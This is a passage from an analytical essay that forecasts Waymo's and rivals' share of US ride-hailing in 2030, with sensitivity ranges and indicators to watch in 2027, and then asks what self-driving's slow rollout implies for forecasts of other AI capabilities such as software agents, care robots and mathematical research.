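The weights are a matter of judgment. The first two methods get the most weight because they use figures from this autumn. Superforecasters get more than experts because they have a record of accuracy and their forecast for 2027 looks more accurate. Goldman Sachs gets little because its forecast for 2026 was far off and it does business with companies it analyses.

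The weighted average is 10 per cent, and equal weights would give the same result. Leaving out the slip correction would raise it only to between 11 and 12 per cent.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first two share the assumption about rivals and almost all of them rely on Waymo's record in some way. If Waymo's growth is a misleading guide, averaging the methods would not correct the error.

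### The range and the input that matters most

We can see how uncertain the result of the fleet calculation is by changing one input at a time. Each pair of low and high values below is a judgment, meant to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's fleet in mid-2030 | 12,000 | 33,000 | 70,000 | 4–23% |
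| Rivals' rides as a multiple of Waymo's | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 8–17% |
| Rides per car per day | 18 | 24 | 34 | 8–15% |
| US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion | 5 billion | 9–12% |

The size of Waymo's fleet matters most by far. The low value assumes that the fleet grows by about 35 per cent a year from now on. The high value assumes that Waymo meets its 2027 target and that the fleet then grows by 65 per cent a year. The price of a car isn't in the table because Waymo could pay for any of these fleets. Price would matter more for smaller companies.

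To combine the inputs, let *r* be the factor by which each one raises the share when it takes its more favourable value. If the inputs vary independently, the combined factor is roughly

exp(√[(ln *r*₁)² + (ln *r*₂)² + (ln *r*₃)² + (ln *r*₄)²]).

The upward factors are 2.1, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.1, which combine to about 2.6. The same calculation for the unfavourable values gives about 3.1. Dividing the median of 10 per cent by 3.1 gives a lower bound of 3 per cent, and multiplying it by 2.6 gives an upper bound of 26 per cent.

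The inputs aren't fully independent. A very large fleet would probably mean fewer rides per car, which is a reason to lower the top of the range slightly, to 25 per cent. A serious crash or an industry-wide suspension could shrink Waymo's fleet and its rivals' at the same time, so the bottom could be lower than 3 per cent. In 2025, half of the superforecasters gave medians outside the range of 3 to 25 per cent. They didn't have this year's figures, but their disagreement suggests the range may still be too narrow.

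### What should change the forecast in 2027

A share of 10 per cent in 2030 requires robotaxi rides to roughly double every year. Several figures due in 2027 will show whether that is happening:

- **Waymo's fleet.** The forecast assumes about 10,000 cars at the end of 2027. If Waymo has 20,000, as planned, the fleet calculation rises from 11 to 15 per cent. If it has 7,500, about what its recent growth would produce, the calculation falls to 6.
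- **Weekly rides.** The country should reach about 1.5 million robotaxi rides a week by the end of the year. Fewer than a million would suggest that California's slower growth has spread.
- **Empty miles in California.** If freeway access returns and the share of miles without a rider stays near half, demand is probably the problem, and a larger fleet should count for less.
- **Rides on Tesla's network.** If Tesla or a regulator publishes ride counts comparable to Waymo's, the assumption that rivals will provide half as many rides is too low.
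- **Service in cold cities.** Denver's first winter with Waymo will test whether the cars can keep running in snow. Chang and colleagues also expect launches in Detroit and Minneapolis in 2027. Long suspensions there would weaken the case for reaching all 20 of the largest markets.
- **The end of Waymo's exclusive deal with Uber.** It expires in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. Chang and colleagues found that Waymo's cars gave 30 per cent more rides a day where customers booked them through Uber, so losing those bookings could lower the number of rides per car. Only about an eighth of the fleet is in those two cities, though, so the national effect would be small.

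## What self-driving shows about forecasts for other AI capabilities

Self-driving cars were impressive in demonstrations years before they carried the public, and most places still don't have them. How much we can infer from this about another AI capability depends on how much it resembles driving, though many people conclude that forecasts for other AI capabilities are too early as well.

### The case for pushing AI forecasts back

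In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) compared the mood in the AI industry in January 2025 with the mood in the self-driving industry in 2018. In May 2018 Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. Lee, who had believed since 2017 that self-driving was about to become a large business, was excited. In October 2026 Waymo's whole fleet was nearly 4,000 cars, less than 7 per cent of 62,000.

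The minivan order is a better warning than Musk's promises because Waymo's technology worked. People who were optimistic in 2018 correctly expected that its cars would soon carry the public without a driver, but they overestimated how quickly the service would grow.

Karpathy explained the delay in self-driving on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He said demonstrations go back to a Carnegie Mellon truck in 1986, but a product has to cope with everything it meets on the road. He thought the gap between demonstration and product was widest where failures do serious harm, because each extra nine of reliability takes as much work as the last. He accepted that many jobs aren't like this, but he thought software that people rely on is, since one mistake can leak the personal data of millions.

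Brooks had made a more formal argument in May 2019, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. He reasoned that AGI could do whatever a person can, including drive, so it couldn't arrive before a car that drives as well as a person. Urmson had said driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years, so by this argument AGI would take at least as long.

The first step is sound, but Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years seems to have been for replacing almost every human driver, and an AI could learn to drive long before that happens. A reader pointed Brooks to interviews from the same spring in which Urmson expected small services within five years. Brooks correctly replied that these wouldn't be Level 5.

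The argument also doesn't imply a gap between the arrival of self-driving cars and AGI. If researchers built AGI by another route, it might solve driving in the same year. The argument applies only to AGI, because an AI can write software or prove theorems without being able to drive.

### Why driving may be unusually slow

A self-driving car has to react immediately and can't undo a mistake, whereas programmers can test code before anyone uses it and rewrite it if it fails. Christiano made this point in 2023, arguing that most jobs depend less than driving does on never making a mistake in a rare situation.

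An unreliable system becomes useful much sooner when its work is easy to check. Supervising a Level 2 car takes as long as driving it, but a programmer might need only an hour to check code that would have taken a day to write. Most AI tools at work are closer to Level 2 than to Level 4, because a person still checks the result. Comparing their arrival with that of unsupervised cars is therefore misleading. A closer comparison is with supervised systems, such as the Level 2 highway system Tesla released in 2015.

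Karpathy soon changed his mind about software. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he said in October 2025 that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, would take another decade to get right. In November he was still writing about 80 per cent of his code by hand. By December agents were writing about 80 per cent of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He still advised people to watch the agents "like a hawk", because they made subtle mistakes. His reversal therefore concerns supervised work and doesn't refute what he said about software that has to run safely without anyone checking it.

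AI also trains faster on tasks whose results are easy to check. In a November 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy called ease of checking the best predictor of what AI will learn to do well. A model improves fastest when it can start a task again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each one. A car on a public road can't start again after a crash, and simulators don't cover every situation. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a major reason self-driving took so long was that developers needed field trials to collect data for each generation of software.

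Self-driving has improved much more slowly than some other AI capabilities. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by the AI testing organization METR, compares progress in several fields by time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. METR found that time horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. For Tesla's driving software, it used the distance between disengagements that owners had recorded and found a doubling time of about 20 months. Owners may use the software mainly where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. But Waymo's disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 gave doubling times of 14 to 26 months, and 20 months is in the middle of that range.

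A short doubling time matters most when a job needs high reliability. If an AI fails at a constant rate, the tasks it completes 99 per cent of the time are shorter than those it completes half the time by a factor of

ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69.

Making up that factor takes 6.1 doublings, which is about ten years at 20 months per doubling and about two years at four months. The same demand for reliability that delayed cars for a decade might therefore delay software by only a couple of years.

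Two years may be too short, though, because failures aren't spread evenly across tasks. Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb that models always complete about a third of tasks at the 50 per cent mark, sometimes complete another third and never complete the rest. Retrying helps only with the tasks that a model sometimes completes.

Larger models are also harder to run in a car than in a chatbot, because the car's computer draws on its battery while a chatbot runs in a data centre. Suppose a driving computer draws 36 watts and the car has a 55 kWh battery that lasts ten hours. The computer uses about 0.65 per cent of the battery. At ten times the power it would use 6.5 per cent, and at a hundred times, 65 per cent.

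This is probably only part of the explanation. A company could fill a few test cars with expensive computers, and if those cars could then drive anywhere, the company would have a strong reason to show them off.

Self-driving companies also have to buy cars, open depots and get permits, while a new chatbot can reach all its users in a day. These requirements explain much of the slow growth since Waymo opened to the public in 2020, but little of the eleven years of development before that. Work that needs no vehicles can change slowly too. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

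Patel offered Karpathy another reason to expect faster progress elsewhere. Self-driving developers spent much of their time teaching cars to recognise what they saw and respond sensibly to anything unusual, and today's general models can already do much of that. Putting AI into a new job might therefore be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city than inventing one. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because the general models still made many mistakes. If Patel is right, Waymo's expansion from six metropolitan areas to 15 services in 2026 is a better guide to other AI than the company's first decade.

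### Christiano's comparison with transformative AI

When Christiano conceded his bets on robotaxis in 2023, he compared them with his forecast for transformative AI, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He gave such systems roughly a 30 per cent chance of arriving by July 2033, about the same chance he thought, in hindsight, he should have given robotaxis in 2016.

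He had spent thousands of hours thinking about AI, compared with 10 to 20 on self-driving.

Experts in the two fields also disagreed with his forecasts in opposite directions. People working on self-driving had tended to think his 30 per cent chance of robotaxis by 2023 was too high. For transformative AI by 2033, the AGI researchers he respected most, who he thought had the best record over the previous decade, tended to think 30 per cent was too low. If he should have listened to insiders' doubts about robotaxis, then by the same reasoning he should now raise his AI forecast.

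This is a good reply to anyone who thinks both fields were equally hyped, but it relies on the views of a few people. Only three of the people he consulted in 2016 worked on self-driving cars, and he chose which AI researchers to trust. Many AI researchers also work for companies that benefit from high expectations, but so did the self-driving engineers who doubted him.

Christiano became slightly more sceptical after losing, and a simple calculation shows why the change was small. Suppose a forecaster thinks that either 60 or 30 per cent of the AI breakthroughs they find plausible will arrive on time, and considers the two rates equally likely. They would give the next breakthrough a 45 per cent chance of arriving on time. After one miss, the probability that the 60 per cent rate is correct falls from 50 to 36 per cent, and the forecast for the next breakthrough falls only to 41 per cent.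 This assumes that the forecaster's judgment is equally good for self-driving and other AI capabilities. If it isn't, the miss should matter even less.

### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too slow

Unlike the self-driving forecasts, more recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had done somewhat better. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, though just slightly.

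Todd also underestimated AI progress in his own forecasts. In August 2025, as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September. Cotra (2026) describes a similar error about software in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she expected the best model's time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and she considered her forecast much too conservative.

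The same institute's superforecasters look more accurate than its experts on robotaxis in 2027 because they expected slower growth. But similar caution made their forecasts about AI in mathematics worse, so a forecaster can't apply the same correction to forecasts of every AI capability.

Company leaders' forecasts show the same difference. Todd found that events they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. New self-driving abilities took at least four times as long as executives had promised. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for predicting very fast progress, was only moderately early. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. Those figures correspond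 to waits 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as predicted, close to the ratio of 1.4 for Christiano's first robotaxi forecast.

Todd's scoring is biased toward finding forecasts too slow, because we can tell that a forecast was too slow as soon as the event happens, but we can't tell that one was too fast until its date has passed. Some of today's predictions for 2030 may still prove too early, as the self-driving predictions for 2020 did.

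Many of his examples are also benchmarks, which are tidier than ordinary work. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026, OpenAI's and Google's records of their own AI use show that the models complete much shorter tasks in practice than benchmark trends suggest. The length of task that AI could complete at an 80 per cent success rate inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than those trends implied. This looks much like Karpathy's gap between a demonstration and a product.

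Revenue is harder to dismiss as evidence, because customers pay for what they can use. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Forecasts of AI capabilities therefore need a different correction from forecasts of AI's economic effects.

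### Which capabilities resemble driving

When computers beat the best human chess players in 1997, they still couldn't do most other things. Some early AI researchers had believed that a machine that played great chess would have the core of human thought, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. Driving could mislead forecasters in the opposite way, making them expect other capabilities too late if they assume that AI must master driving before work that looks harder.

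Four features of a capability help show whether the self-driving record applies to it. The table compares driving with a similar capability, a robot lifting elderly people out of bed, and a very different one, mathematical research.

| Feature | Driving | Lifting a person | Mathematical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Injury or death | Injury or death | A wasted attempt |
| Ease of checking | Millions of miles for rare failures | Many thousands of lifts | People or software can check each proof |
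| Physical rollout | Cars, depots and permits | Robots, repairs and probably permits | None |
| Room to scale | Limited by the computer in the car | Limited where the robot must react quickly | Limited mainly by budget |

According to ArcaMax, Brooks's 2018 predictions included the care robot, a machine that could help elderly people wash, use the toilet and get in and out of bed. Its work resembles driving on all four features. The robot may even be harder to train, because car makers can record millions of people driving, but nobody has comparable recordings of carers lifting patients.

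A demonstration of an easier household task would be weak evidence of when a robot that can safely lift people will arrive. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. A robot that drops a shirt can pick it up and start again, but a mistake in lifting a person could seriously injure them. If carers seriously injured someone once in 100,000 lifts, a robot would need about 300,000 lifts without a serious injury to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe. A hundred robots each doing ten lifts a day would take 300 days, and the test might have to start again after a major software update.

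Suppose a company demonstrates a lifting robot at the end of 2027 and promises to start selling one that works unsupervised at the end of 2029. If we multiply the two-year wait by four, as for executives' promises about self-driving, the date moves to the end of 2035. If an independent forecaster had predicted the end of 2029, we would multiply the wait by 1.4, and the date would move only to the autumn of 2030.

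Mathematical research differs from driving on every feature, and the same correction would have made a bad forecast about mathematics worse. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. These are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. Multiplying the researchers' wait by 1.4 would have moved their date to about 2066, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

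Software falls between the two cases, and how people use it matters more than how hard it is to write. The driving record is a poor guide for code that a programmer reviews before release. It is a much better guide for an agent that changes a hospital's or a bank's systems with nobody checking, because a rare error there can do serious harm before anyone notices.
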